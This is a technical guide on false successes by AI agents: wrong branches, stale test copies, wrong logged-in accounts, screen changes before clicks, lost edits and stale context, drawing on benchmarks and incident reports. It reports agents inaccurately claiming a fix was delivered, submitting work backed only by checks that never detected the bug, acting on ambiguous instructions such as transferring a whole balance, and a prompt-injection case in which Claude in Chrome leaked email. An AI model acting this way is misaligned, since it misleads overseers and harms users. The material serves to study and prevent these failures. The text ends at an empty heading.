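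### Fixes that missed the pull request

An agent may test the right code and then deliver it to the wrong place. In session r4055, an agent pushed a fix for a project's release process to a pull request's branch and reported that the fix was "already on that PR". But the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, and a merge doesn't include commits added to the branch afterward. Looking for the fix on the branch would have seemed to confirm the report, because the fix was there.

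In session r6748, 225 tests passed, but the agent pushed to the wrong repository. The pull request tracked a branch in a fork (a contributor's own copy of the repository), but the agent had created a branch with a slightly different name in the main repository. The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under the expected branch name, but still to the main repository, so the pull request did not change. The agent then found the mistake, pushed to the fork, and confirmed that the pull request pointed to its commit and could merge cleanly.

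That last check would have been just as easy after the first push. Yang and colleagues selected sessions in which a user objected and the agent admitted the problem, so these cases show how the mistake happens but not how often it occurs.

### Printing what the check examined

An agent can catch most of these errors by printing an identifier along with the result of each check.

| Possible mistake | What to print | What it should match |
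|---|---|---|
| Wrong folder or worktree | Absolute path of the tested file | The file the agent edited |
| Installed copy | Path from which the test loaded the package | The source folder |
| Old build | Build identifier stored in the program | The build the agent just made |
| Old process | Process start time and the commit it is running | A start after deployment, and the new commit |
| Wrong branch or repository | The pull request's status and latest commit | An open pull request with the agent's commit |

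The version identifier has to come from the system being tested. If a script prints the commit hash of the agent's folder next to a health result from the server, the output can seem to show that the server is running that commit even when it is running something else. A recent start time doesn't confirm the version either, because a server can restart with the old build.

A commit hash doesn't cover uncommitted edits, so two folders can show the same hash but contain different code. The same change can also have a different hash after a squash merge, which combines several commits into a new one. A search for the original hash then won't find a fix that is in the product, so the agent has to compare the contents of the files.

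Another option is to run the check somewhere that has no old copies. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark on updating insecure software components, tests the agent's files in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own empty caches. Nothing the agent left outside the repository can affect the result. The benchmark also counts a test as failed if it passed before the agent's changes but is now missing or skipped.

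### Breaking the code on purpose

A matching path shows that the test loaded the right file, but the test may still not detect the bug. The agent can check both by deliberately introducing an error and confirming that the test fails.

In the invoicing example, suppose the bug appeared last month and the installed copy of the package is older. The agent edits the source but makes a mistake, so the due dates are still wrong. It then writes a good test, which checks that an invoice dated 1 March with 14 days to pay is due on 15 March. The test passes because it loads the installed copy, which never had the bug.

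1. It changes the function in the source file to return the invoice date, 1 March, and runs the test again. The test still passes, so something is wrong with the check.
2. It prints `due_dates.__file__` from inside the test. The path leads to the folder of installed packages. (A separate Python command might search different folders and print a different path.)
3. It runs `pip install -e .` and repeats the test with the deliberate error still in place. The test now fails because it received 1 March instead of 15 March. The message matters, since a failure caused by a missing package would prove nothing about the test.
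4. It restores its original edit and runs the test again. The test fails, this time because of the agent's real mistake. The agent corrects the function and the test passes.
5. It reads the output of `git diff`, which lists the uncommitted changes, to make sure that the deliberate error is gone.

Programmers usually call this mutation testing. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) calls it a "falsification test" and argues that it is especially important when the same agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges whether the tests are good enough.

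Running a check on the original buggy code shows whether it can detect the bug. Xu and Wu (2026) did this in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, using the checks that agents ran after their first edit in 643 runs on 110 bugs. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0 percent also passed on the original code. Such checks can show that the agent has not broken something else, but not that it fixed the bug. In 23.8 percent of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted its work with only this kind of passing check.

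Agents that write their tests last can easily miss this, because a test written after the fix may never have run on the buggy code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 patches in which agents had edited tests. In 52.0 percent, the agent made its last necessary code change before writing any of the tests that remained in the patch. It wrote at least one of them before that change in only 16.7 percent.

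Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent, after each passing check, whether that check passed on the buggy code too. With this feedback, 13.6 percent of runs ended without relevant evidence, compared with 21.4 percent when the agent received only a general reminder. The difference was smaller than the ten points they had decided in advance would matter in practice, and the agent fixed about 66 percent of the bugs either way. In a smaller trial with a second model, the specific feedback did no better than the reminder. So there is only weak evidence that the method gets more bugs fixed, and it is much more useful for deciding whether to believe a passing test.

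When code is broken deliberately to check a test, the choice of error affects how much the agent learns. In one exercise, *SWE Atlas* (2026), which evaluates the tests that agents write, replaced the whole body of an email-processing function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's test called the right function but still passed, because it used only already-processed messages, for which zero was the correct result.

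Catching one deliberate error is also weak evidence that a test will catch others. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) ran twelve checks against ten new errors and caught five. The checks missed three because no test used an input that triggered them, and two because they damaged internal data that no check inspected. A single error is enough to show that a test reads the edited file, but testing the billing code thoroughly would take many more.

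A test can also legitimately keep passing after the code changes, because some changes don't affect the code's results. And a test that fails on the buggy code can still wrongly reject a correct solution. In Xu and Wu's data, 26.9 percent of the checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's version also failed on the developers' own fix, because they depended on details of the agent's solution.

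The agent should make these deliberate errors only in a copy that nobody else is using. It shouldn't break the live invoicing service to test the health check. On the live service, it can compare the commit the running server reports with the one it pushed, then create a test invoice to check the due date.

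## Actions taken in the wrong logged-in account

In the invoicing example, the browser may still be logged in to the developer's personal account when the agent posts the company's notice. The page shows that the post is live, but it is under the developer's name, where few of the company's customers will see it.

The agent's action didn't name an account. It was a click at a point on the screen, and the browser supplied the login:

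1. When the developer logged in, the site gave the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that identifies the session. The browser sends it back with every later request to that site.
2. The model requests a click on the button, and the browser sends the notice together with the personal account's cookie.
3. The server finds a valid session for the personal account and checks whether that account may post, which it may.
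4. The server publishes the notice and returns a confirmation page, which reaches the model as a screenshot.

Ambient credentials are logins or keys already present in a browser or shell, which an action uses without naming them. If an agent mistakenly posts from a developer's personal account, the server cannot detect the mistake, because it would receive the same request if the developer had meant to post from that account.

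Using the wrong account produces a false success only if that account has permission to do what the agent attempts. *Cross-organization authentication*, part of the documentation for the coding-agent tool Squad, describes the less harmful case, in which agents inherit the user's login and a command fails with an error such as "Bad credentials" if that login has no access to the repository. On a social network, any account can post, so a post from the wrong account goes through without an error.

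### Which account a browser uses

A browser profile is a separate set of cookies, saved logins and settings, and one profile can hold several accounts for the same site. For example, a user can be signed in to work and personal Google accounts at the same time, and Google treats one of them as the default. To find the default, users can click on their profile picture and look for the word "Default", according to Flowshot's help page *Multiple Google accounts detected*.

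Gmail identifies each logged-in account by a number in the web address, such as `/u/0/` or `/u/1/`. If the agent opens an address without the number, it will usually get the default account. The numbers depend on the order the user signed in to the accounts, so an address that opened the work account last week may open the personal one today. The blog post *Google* lists creating documents in the wrong account as one result of mixing accounts in one profile.

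Logging out of a service doesn't always make it possible to switch accounts. *Bug report* (2026) describes a user of the online service Lucid, with personal and client accounts, who logged out, chose "Log in with Google" and went straight back into the previous account, even after deleting Lucid's cookies. Google had probably kept its own session and supplied the same account again. This user was working without an agent, but an agent that tried to switch accounts this way could also end up back in the previous account.

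An agent may also be using a different browser from the one the user has in mind. *Agent opens links via open_resource (Chrome Beta) then asks for forum login*, a report by a user of the code editor Cursor, describes such a case. Cursor's built-in agent opened a link in the user's Chrome and asked the user to log in. The user logged in there, but the agent was working in Cursor's own browser tab, which has separate cookies, so it kept reporting that the user was logged out. The problem was easy to notice only because the agent's tab had no login at all. If that tab had been logged in to another account, the agent could have continued without an error.

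An agent's command can even run in a browser on another computer. Bay Security's *Claude's Browser Extension* (2026) reports that the Chrome extension through which Claude operates a browser connected all the browsers on one Anthropic account to a shared channel. Any command that did not specify a device ran on all of them. In Bay's test, Claude Code asked for the open tabs on one machine, received those of another and carried on. Bay also reports an unplanned case in which a command meant for one laptop ran on an engineer's machine in the next room.

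Bay sells a product for controlling such commands, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but it says Anthropic confirmed that the behavior is intended. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks the user to pick a browser if it finds several connected, then keeps using that one. That should prevent this kind of mix-up, but picking a browser doesn't determine which accounts are logged in there.

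Services that run agents for many customers face a further problem. They may keep a pool of browsers open, because starting a new one takes several seconds. tianpan.co's *Browser Agent Session Bleed* explains how a login can then pass from one customer to the next:

1. An agent finishes a task in customer A's sales system, and the service returns the browser to the pool without fully clearing it.
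2. A task for customer B arrives, and the service assigns it the same browser.
3. The agent opens the sales system. The browser sends A's cookie, so the site displays A's dashboard.
4. The agent does B's work in A's account, while the log records a successful page load, a screenshot and a click.

Deleting the cookies may not be enough, because websites can also store login data in databases inside the browser, and cached pages and saved form entries can remain. The post recommends a new browser context for each request. A context is an isolated session within a browser that is already running, so creating one takes few resources. The post explains how the mistake can happen but describes no actual incident, so it provides little evidence of how often services make it.

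### Which account a command uses

Command-line tools pick up logins in a similar way, but their documentation states the rules precisely. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists ten places where its tool can find credentials and settings, in order of priority. Options typed in the command come first, followed by environment variables, which are values that a shell passes to the programs it starts. Files on disk come later, and the cloud server running the tool comes last.

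Suppose an agent works for a consultancy with two clients. It sets the variable `AWS_PROFILE` to `client-b`, but the shell already contains access keys for client A. AWS specifies that access keys in environment variables override the profile named in `AWS_PROFILE`. The agent's next command therefore runs in client A's account, and if that command creates a database, the tool returns a normal success message. The agent could have avoided this by adding `--profile client-b` to the command.

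Kubernetes runs software on groups of computers called clusters, and a company might have one cluster for testing and another that serves customers. Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* explains that its tool kubectl takes the cluster and the user from the "current context" in a settings file, unless the command names another context with `--context`. This setting persists between sessions, so if a developer switches to the customer cluster on Friday and forgets to switch back, an agent trying to delete "the old test database" on Monday will look for it in the customer cluster. When the settings come from several files, kubectl uses the current context from the first file that sets one, so changing it in a later file has no effect.

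GitHub's command-line tool, gh, keeps one active account for each site. According to GitHub's *Multiple Accounts with the CLI*, switching the active account changes the login for gh, and for `git push` if git gets its credentials from gh. When gh first supported multiple accounts, it did not automatically select one based on the folder or repository.

GitHub's command-line tool, gh, could easily mislead an agent about which account it is using. If there are exactly two accounts, `gh auth switch` changes to the inactive one, as GitHub's *gh-auth-switch* describes, so an agent that runs it a second time to be safe returns to the account it wanted to leave. When the agent logs out of the active account, gh switches to a remaining one, and the next command may succeed under that account when the agent would have expected a login error. A token in the variable `GH_TOKEN` also takes precedence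 over all stored logins, according to GitHub's *gh environment*.

If git logs in to GitHub over SSH, the active gh account doesn't affect which account git uses. SSH may offer every key it has loaded, and GitHub accepts the first one registered to a GitHub account.

Each git commit contains an author's name and email address as plain text, separate from the login used to push it. Environment variables override git's own settings for these, according to a change to its documentation, Git's *Merge branch 'bc/author-committer-doc'*. GitHub matches the email address to an account, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*. An agent can therefore push with the company's login while the developer's personal account appears as the author. This doesn't give the personal account access to the repository, but it can reveal a connection that the developer wanted to keep private. In *Background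 Agents*, a Cursor user complained of a related leak, in which an agent started under a second GitHub account opened pull requests that named the user's main account.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write in its own folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing data.

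According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and could not specify which to use for a given file. An agent's click also doesn't specify which account's authority to use. GNU's *Confused deputy* attributes the problem to separating designation (naming the thing to act on) from authorization. The agent designates a button, but the authorization comes from whichever account is logged in on the browser.

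Tymshare first gave the compiler a way to "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify an object and permit the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler could write the debugging output only to that file. The `--profile` option in AWS resembles switching hats, while a key that can post only from the company's account is closer to a capability.

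Unlike Tymshare's user, who got the compiler to do something the user had no right to do, the developer is allowed to post from either account. Access rules can't catch the mistake, because the only thing wrong with the post is that the developer meant to use the other account. Even a capability wouldn't help if the developer gave the agent the one for the personal account.

The pooled browser is much closer to Hardy's case, since customer B's agent uses authority that belongs to A. Attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in text the agent reads are also much closer to it. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one from 2026 in which a request to summarize an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the victim's email and take over other accounts. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents to address this kind of problem.

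### Whether agents stop to ask

An agent that isn't sure which account the user meant could ask. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents behave when they have good reason to stop. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. In 30, the request seems innocent until the agent reads the material involved. Another 30 are ambiguous or lack a necessary detail, and the last 30 are contradictory or impossible. The researchers ran nine models and had another model judge the results, which agreed with human reviewers 93.75 percent of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

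Blind goal-directedness means pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The agents showed it in 80.8 percent of tasks on average, and completed the undesired action in 41.3 percent. For the ambiguous tasks, which are the most relevant to accounts, the figures were 74.0 and 42.6 percent. In one of these, GPT-4.1 was told to transfer money, but the instruction left the amount and the account unclear. It chose the checking account and sent the whole balance of $2,350.

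That is good evidence that agents keep going when they lack information, but it does not measure how often they use the wrong account. Shayegani and colleagues kept only tasks that reliably produced the behavior in trial runs, so ordinary requests would almost certainly give a lower rate. The agents' instructions also made it hard for them to ask which account to use. The default prompt allowed them to return only code or a marker for waiting, failing or finishing, and discouraged them from declaring failure easily. The prompt for OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview also instructed it not to ask for confirmation because the user wouldn't be watching.

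Better instructions helped some models more than others. When the researchers told the agents to consider safety and context and to reflect before each step, Claude Opus 4's rate on the ambiguous tasks fell from 56.7 to 20.0 percent. GPT-5's rate fell only from 86.6 to 73.3 percent, and the model completed the undesired action in one more task than before. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

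Neither BLIND-ACT nor any of the reports described above gives a rate for wrong-account actions. The Cursor and Lucid complaints and Bay's account of its own research are anecdotes. They show that the mix-ups can happen, and the official documentation confirms how the command-line ones work, but a company couldn't estimate its risk from this evidence. Bug reports probably miss many cases, because a user who receives a normal confirmation has no reason to file one.

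### Confirming the account

The simplest check is to read the account's identifier just before the action and compare it with the one the user named. On a website, the agent can open the account menu and read the email address or handle. A display name or photo isn't enough, because people often use the same ones for several accounts. On the command line, each tool can print the identity it would use, and most also let the agent specify the identity in the command.

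| Tool | Prints the identity | Sets the identity for one command |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | `aws sts get-caller-identity` | `--profile` |
| kubectl | `kubectl config view --minify` | `--context` |
| gh | `gh api /user` | `GH_TOKEN` before the command |
| git commit | `git var GIT_AUTHOR_IDENT` | `GIT_AUTHOR_NAME` and `GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL` before the command |

Checking which account is logged in takes one extra call, but the agent has to make it in the same browser or shell, with the same options, as the action itself. If the agent runs `aws sts get-caller-identity` without `--profile` and then adds `--profile` to the real command, it may have checked a different login. The account can also change after the check, for example if another agent runs `gh auth switch`. Specifying the identity in the command keeps such a switch from affecting it. The identity could still be mislabeled, since someone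 may have saved client A's keys under the name `client-b`, so the agent should compare the account number that AWS returns with the client's real one.

To check that it's logged in to the right account, the agent also needs to know which account the user meant. "Post it from our account" doesn't give a handle, and if the agent takes one from the account menu, it will match the account already in use even if that account is wrong. The user can list the right identifiers once in the project's instruction file. If the file doesn't list them, the agent should ask before it posts.

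Some harnesses ask the user to approve risky actions, but this helps only if the request shows which account the agent is using. A commenter on *Two browser-agent failures we kept seeing* (2026) points out that otherwise a person may approve an action for a different identity than they think.

Keeping accounts in separate browser profiles prevents more mistakes than checking which account is active each time. *Using Chrome Profiles with Your Brown Google Workspace Account*, from Brown University's computing service, OIT, recommends a separate Chrome profile for each Google account. OpenClaw, an agent program, creates its own browser profile and can also attach to the user's existing Chrome. The dedicated profile is safer if the user logs in there only to the accounts the agent needs. The user has to log in again in each profile, which is tedious with two-factor codes, and can still log in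 to the wrong account. Some tools also work poorly with several profiles. *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, advises enabling Claude's extension in only one profile.

For commands, the equivalent is a key that works only for the intended account and task. If the agent's shell holds only a key for client B, a command aimed at client A's database will fail with an error, which the agent can report. The company has to create, renew and revoke these keys, and they don't prevent mistakes within the right account. They also don't prevent commits with the wrong author email, because git doesn't verify the address. *Claude Code Using Your Personal Email?*, a post by the vendor Aident, suggests rejecting the wrong address with a hook, a script that git runs before each commit, but warns that `--no-verify` skips it.

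After the action, the agent can check that the result appears in the intended account. For the notice, it should look on the company's public page in a private window with no login. If it opens "My posts" in the original window, it will find the notice under the developer's name and may take that as confirmation. To check something that isn't public, such as a sent email, the agent needs a separate session in which it has confirmed which account is logged in.

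A read-back can't recall an email or a payment that has already been sent. It can also miss a new post, because a slow site may take a minute or two to display it. If the notice still isn't on the company's page, the agent should check the developer's personal account before trying again. Posting a second time would put the notice on the company's page but leave the first one under the developer's name.

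## Clicks, edits and answers based on out-of-date information

A click can go wrong even when the browser is logged in to the company's account and the agent has found the button that posts the notice, because the agent chose the click from a screenshot that is several seconds old by the time the harness clicks. The agent's information about files and facts can also go out of date, often over much longer periods. A colleague may edit a function after the agent reads it, or a new version of the product may go live after the agent looks up which one is running.

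Stale context is information the agent still relies on after the thing it describes has changed. It can easily produce a false success, because an action often goes through on whatever is there now, and an outdated answer reads the same as a current one.

### The gap between the screenshot and the click

The screen can change while the model is deciding where to click. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, because a program checks something at one moment and relies on it later.

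*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between the screenshot and the action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

A simple model illustrates the risk, though it is not a measurement. If changes arrive at random at an average rate r, and the gap lasts for a time t, the chance of at least one change during the gap is

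1 − exp(−rt)

With one change a minute and a gap of 8 seconds, rt is 8/60, and the chance of a change during the gap is about 12 percent. If a task needs 20 clicks with the same gap before each, the chance that at least one gap contains a change is about 93 percent. Most of these changes would be harmless, such as a clock advancing by a minute, so far fewer clicks would go wrong. But real changes don't arrive evenly, and web pages often change most just after they load, when an agent is likely to take its screenshot.

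Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an example from the Forbes homepage. The page loads normally, and the agent decides to click on an article. Before it clicks, an advertisement appears over part of the same area, so the click opens the advertiser's page. Nobody has attacked the agent, and a person would probably have noticed the advertisement and waited.

### How often actions went astray

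Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Something relevant to the task changed on each page while the agent was deciding what to do.

| What changed | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A rotating display moves from item A to item B | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A price rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 10 of 10 |
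| Validity | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes identify the page element to click instead of giving its coordinates. If the element moves, the click follows it, and if the element disappears, the action usually fails. Another agent, Midscene, read the structure of the page but clicked by coordinates, and it didn't cope with the layout changes. But identifying the element doesn't help when a price changes, because the click still lands on the "Buy" button.

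Xu changed the screen one second after each screenshot. When a new window covered the whole screen, 66.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's clicks landed on it, as did all of those from GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus. None of Claude's clicks landed on a small banner in the corner, because it didn't cover the target. When the web page itself changed without a visible trace, between 91.1 and 100 percent of actions were misdirected, depending on the model.

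These rates are high partly because both papers study what an attacker could do, so in most of their tests the change was timed to fall within the gap. The results show that agents seldom notice such a change, but not how often one happens in ordinary work, which would depend heavily on the websites and applications involved.

### Checking again just before the click

Both papers propose that the harness check again immediately before it acts. Xu's version takes a second screenshot and compares it with the first. It cancels the click if the area around the target looks different, if more than 0.2 percent of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a new window has a title such as "Warning". With Claude, this caught every visible change in 180 trials and added less than 0.1 seconds to each action. It caught almost none of the invisible page changes, because the two screenshots were identical.

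The version by Jiang and colleagues works inside the browser, which records changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes while the model is deciding. If it has recorded none by the time the model chooses an action, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise the harness cancels it and alerts the user. The researchers added this check to one agent, OpenAI's sample application for computer use, and ran each of their 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the agent failed at least once in every case. With it, the agent never carried out the wrong action, and the delay was under 0.05 seconds. Telling the model to be careful about page updates made no difference, unsurprisingly, because the model can't account for a change that comes after its decision.

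About 0.13 seconds still pass between this check and the action. In the illustration above, shortening the gap from 8 seconds to 0.13 seconds would reduce the chance of a change from 12 percent to about 0.2 percent.

However, stopping a wrong click doesn't complete the task. If a login code has expired, the agent still has to request another one. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can cause needless pauses, but they don't measure how often. Xu reports no false alarms, though only from 30 trials. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, 0.2 percent is a square about 64 pixels wide, so a small animation might be enough to cancel a click. It would usually be better for the harness to take a new screenshot and let the model choose again than to interrupt the user every time.

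Neither check can detect a price that has changed on the server but not yet on the page, so when making a purchase the agent should read the total on the final confirmation page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could one day accept an action with a condition, such as "click only if this is still the same element". Some file tools already work much like this.

### Edits that overwrite a newer change

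Suppose the due-date function is in a file that also calculates late fees.

1. At 10:00, the agent reads the file.
2. At 10:02, a colleague corrects the late fee and saves the file.
3. At 10:03, the agent writes the whole file back, with its own fix to the due date and the late-fee code as it was at 10:00.

The write succeeds and the due-date tests pass, but the colleague's correction is gone. Programmers call this a lost update.

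A version check prevents an agent from overwriting a file based on an out-of-date copy. When the tool reads the file, it stores the time of the last change or a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Just before writing, it checks that value again and cancels the write if the value has changed. The agent then has to read the new version and redo its edit. A hash is more precise than a timestamp because a program can save the same text again and change only the time.

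Anthropic documents a check of this kind for Claude Code. Before version 2.1.208, the edit tool refused to change any file that had changed on disk since Claude last read it. It now allows the edit if the passage to be replaced still appears exactly and unambiguously in the current file, and it reports to Claude that the file contains other changes. Because the tool replaces only that passage, the colleague's late fee would survive. The combined code could still be wrong. If the colleague had changed a function that the due-date code calls, so that it counted working days instead of calendar days, the agent's edit would apply cleanly but the code would produce the wrong date. The agent therefore still needs to reread the file and rerun the tests.

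The timing of the check also matters. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a blog post about the program's code, Claude Code checks once before asking the user to approve the edit, so that the user doesn't review a change that can't go ahead. It checks again immediately before the write, because the user may have taken several minutes to approve the edit.

A small open-source library for building agents, whose code is on docs.rs, has an edit tool that refuses an edit with the message "File has been modified since last read" if the file's hash differs from the expected one. It checks this only if the caller supplies the expected hash. The tool returns the refusal as a normal result with the field `applied` set to false, not as an error, so a harness that counts only errors would record the refused edit as a successful call.

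These checks cover only writes made through the editing tool, so an agent that runs `cp` or `sed -i` in a shell bypasses them. Similarly, Git normally rejects a push to a shared branch if the server has commits that the agent's copy lacks, but `git push --force` can override this and discard a colleague's work.

### Work that continues after the facts have changed

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 coding agents cope with a change mid-task. The researchers saved each run partway through and continued it twice from that point, once with nothing changed and once with one relevant change, such as a colleague's edit, a new requirement or a replaced tool. They made sure the agent could discover the change and still complete the task.

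All 17 agents did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best results, succeeded in 67.35 percent of the unchanged continuations and 24.79 percent of the changed ones. In the group of scenarios about out-of-date evidence, the agent had to obtain current evidence before editing or accepting the work as complete. Credit required either succeeding in both continuations or finishing the task before the change, and no agent earned any in this group.

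All 17 agents scored zero, but the scoring is strict: an agent fails if it misses any one requirement, even if its code works. In a case based on the software library scikit-learn, GPT-5.6 Sol regained access to the current evidence, then edited the code without looking at that evidence again. The original tests passed, but the run failed because the agent had skipped the required last check and changed more than the task allowed. The result is good evidence that agents don't reliably refresh what they know, but it doesn't show that they produced broken software every time.

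In another case, a colleague added a function to the web framework Django while the agent was working. The agent used this function at first, then removed it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed because none covered the new function. A version check probably wouldn't have stopped this edit either, since the agent had already read the colleague's code.

Huang and colleagues then tried to help five of the agents by telling them that something had changed, letting them look up the current state, and finally removing the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised the combined success rate by 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points, to at most 17.54 percent. For four of the five agents, removing the old conversation gave the largest gain. This suggests that outdated text can mislead a model even when the current information is also available. However, deleting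 the history risks losing instructions that still apply.

### Answers from an earlier reading

An agent can also give a wrong answer without changing anything. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains an online shop. The agent reads a settings file that gives free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When the user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers "no", because the model's input still contains the old version of the file and nothing indicates that the file has changed.

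To measure this, the researchers built 40 question-answering tasks in which the agent first read an altered document. As soon as it had done so, the test program restored the correct text. An agent that relied on its first reading was therefore likely to give the wrong answer. They compared four ways of handling the change:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
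| No notice of the change | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A warning that the file has changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| A list of the changes, which the agent must read before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| The harness updates or removes the old text | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The warning helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. With GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file, but in only 2 of the 8 where the warning was visible and it didn't. In another 14 cases, the warning arrived only as the agent tried to answer, and the agent was right in 4 of them.

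The last method, which Liu and colleagues call Concord, records the source and version of everything the agent reads. When a source changes, the harness finds the passages that came from it. It corrects them if the change is small, and otherwise removes them and makes the agent reread the source. Concord also processed 46.4 percent less text than the list-of-changes method.

The perfect score depends on favorable conditions. The agents had no shell, every source was a local file, and Concord detected only changes made through one particular editing tool. If a colleague saved the settings file from an ordinary text editor, this version of Concord would miss the change. It also doesn't correct any plan or summary the agent has already based on the old text.

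Agents that store memories between sessions have a similar problem, because they can retrieve an old fact even after storing the new one. In one example from *STALE* (2026), a benchmark on outdated memories, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. When a question still assumed that the user lived in Seattle, the memory system ranked the old Seattle entry first and the best entry about Austin tenth. Summaries of past work can also mislead agents. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that in an experiment called ProEvolve, records from earlier versions of an environment led agents to make fewer tool calls but didn't raise their success, and sometimes lowered it. Its analysis suggests that some agents relied on an outdated idea of which tools existed, even though they could have checked the current list.

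A new request can also return old information. Anthropic says Claude Code's tool for reading web pages keeps each response for 15 minutes by default. Suppose the agent reads a company's status page, restarts a failed service and reads the page again five minutes later. The tool may return the page from before the restart, so the agent may restart a service that is already working. If the service was healthy at the first reading but has since failed, the cached page would still show it as healthy. The agent can use `curl` to bypass the tool's stored copy, though the website may keep copies of its own.

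### Instruction files that describe an older project

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md can stay out of date for months because nothing forces anyone to update them when the code changes. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a count in which 26.3 percent of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories had instructions for agents.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked the instruction files in a random sample of 356 repositories for outdated references, using DOCER, an existing program for checking README files. DOCER extracts the names of functions, files and other parts of the code from the instruction file. It flags a name as stale if it was in the code when the developers first added the file but is missing now.

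DOCER flagged at least one reference in 82 repositories, or 23.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 18.8 to 27.2 percent). Few individual references were flagged, only 230 of 18,048, and the typical affected repository had one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand and judged that 32 were correctly flagged, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear.

If about a third of the flagged references aren't clearly stale, many repositories with a single flag may have no problem. But DOCER misses any reference that developers added in a later edit, as well as outdated advice that doesn't name a part of the code. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0 percent as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate. The figure also applies only to public repositories that have these files.

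The harm depends on whether the outdated instruction causes an error. In the pyflow experiment, the missing test folder produced an error that most agents eventually noticed. An outdated rule about how to write code causes no error that would alert them. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Wu with 40 Python projects whose instruction files contradicted the style of the existing code. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed the instruction file in 90.1 percent of choices. Adding one sentence telling them to prioritize the existing code reversed this.

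That sentence helps only if the code is the better guide. If a team has just adopted a new rule and most of its code still follows the old one, the agent would copy the old style.

*Codified Context* (2026), a report on developing a large program with agents, describes a case where an outdated document caused a fault. A game's combat specification still named data fields that the developers had replaced, so the agent connected the damage calculation to the old system. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. The project now runs a script at the start of each session that warns the agent if the code has changed but its specification hasn't. Treude and Baltes recommend automatically searching for names in the documentation that no longer exist in the code whenever developers change it. Both checks take little effort, but neither shows whether a rule that names nothing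 in the code still applies.

### Recording the time and source of each fact

An agent can avoid many of these errors by recording where and when it learned each fact that might change. Instead of "the fix is live", it could write "the health page showed the server on commit 3f9a1c at 14:05". If the developer asks at 15:30 whether customers have the fix, the agent knows which page to reread. It should also say in its answer when it reread the page, because a colleague could restore the old version a minute later.

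A price, a branch or the status of a server might change at any time, so it makes sense for the agent to check it again before any answer or action that depends on it, particularly if the action is hard to undo. The agent doesn't need to reread information that rarely changes, such as the number of an issued invoice, before every step. When a tool accepts an expected version, the agent should supply it so that the tool rejects the action if something has changed since the last reading.

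An agent also needs to record the source of each conclusion so that it can check the conclusion again before acting on it. Suppose the agent searches the code at 11:00, finds nothing that uses an old database table, and notes that the table is safe to delete. By the afternoon, a colleague may have added code that uses it. The agent wouldn't learn this by rereading its note, so it has to repeat the search before it deletes the table.

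## Edits and clean-ups that remove needed content

An agent can lose content even when it has the current version of a file and nobody else is editing it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to change one setting in the invoicing software, and the agent rewrites the settings file but leaves out three other settings. The editing tool confirms the write, and the requested setting has the right value. The developer may not notice the loss until the software needs one of the missing settings, perhaps at the end of the month.

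### How an edit that applies cleanly loses content

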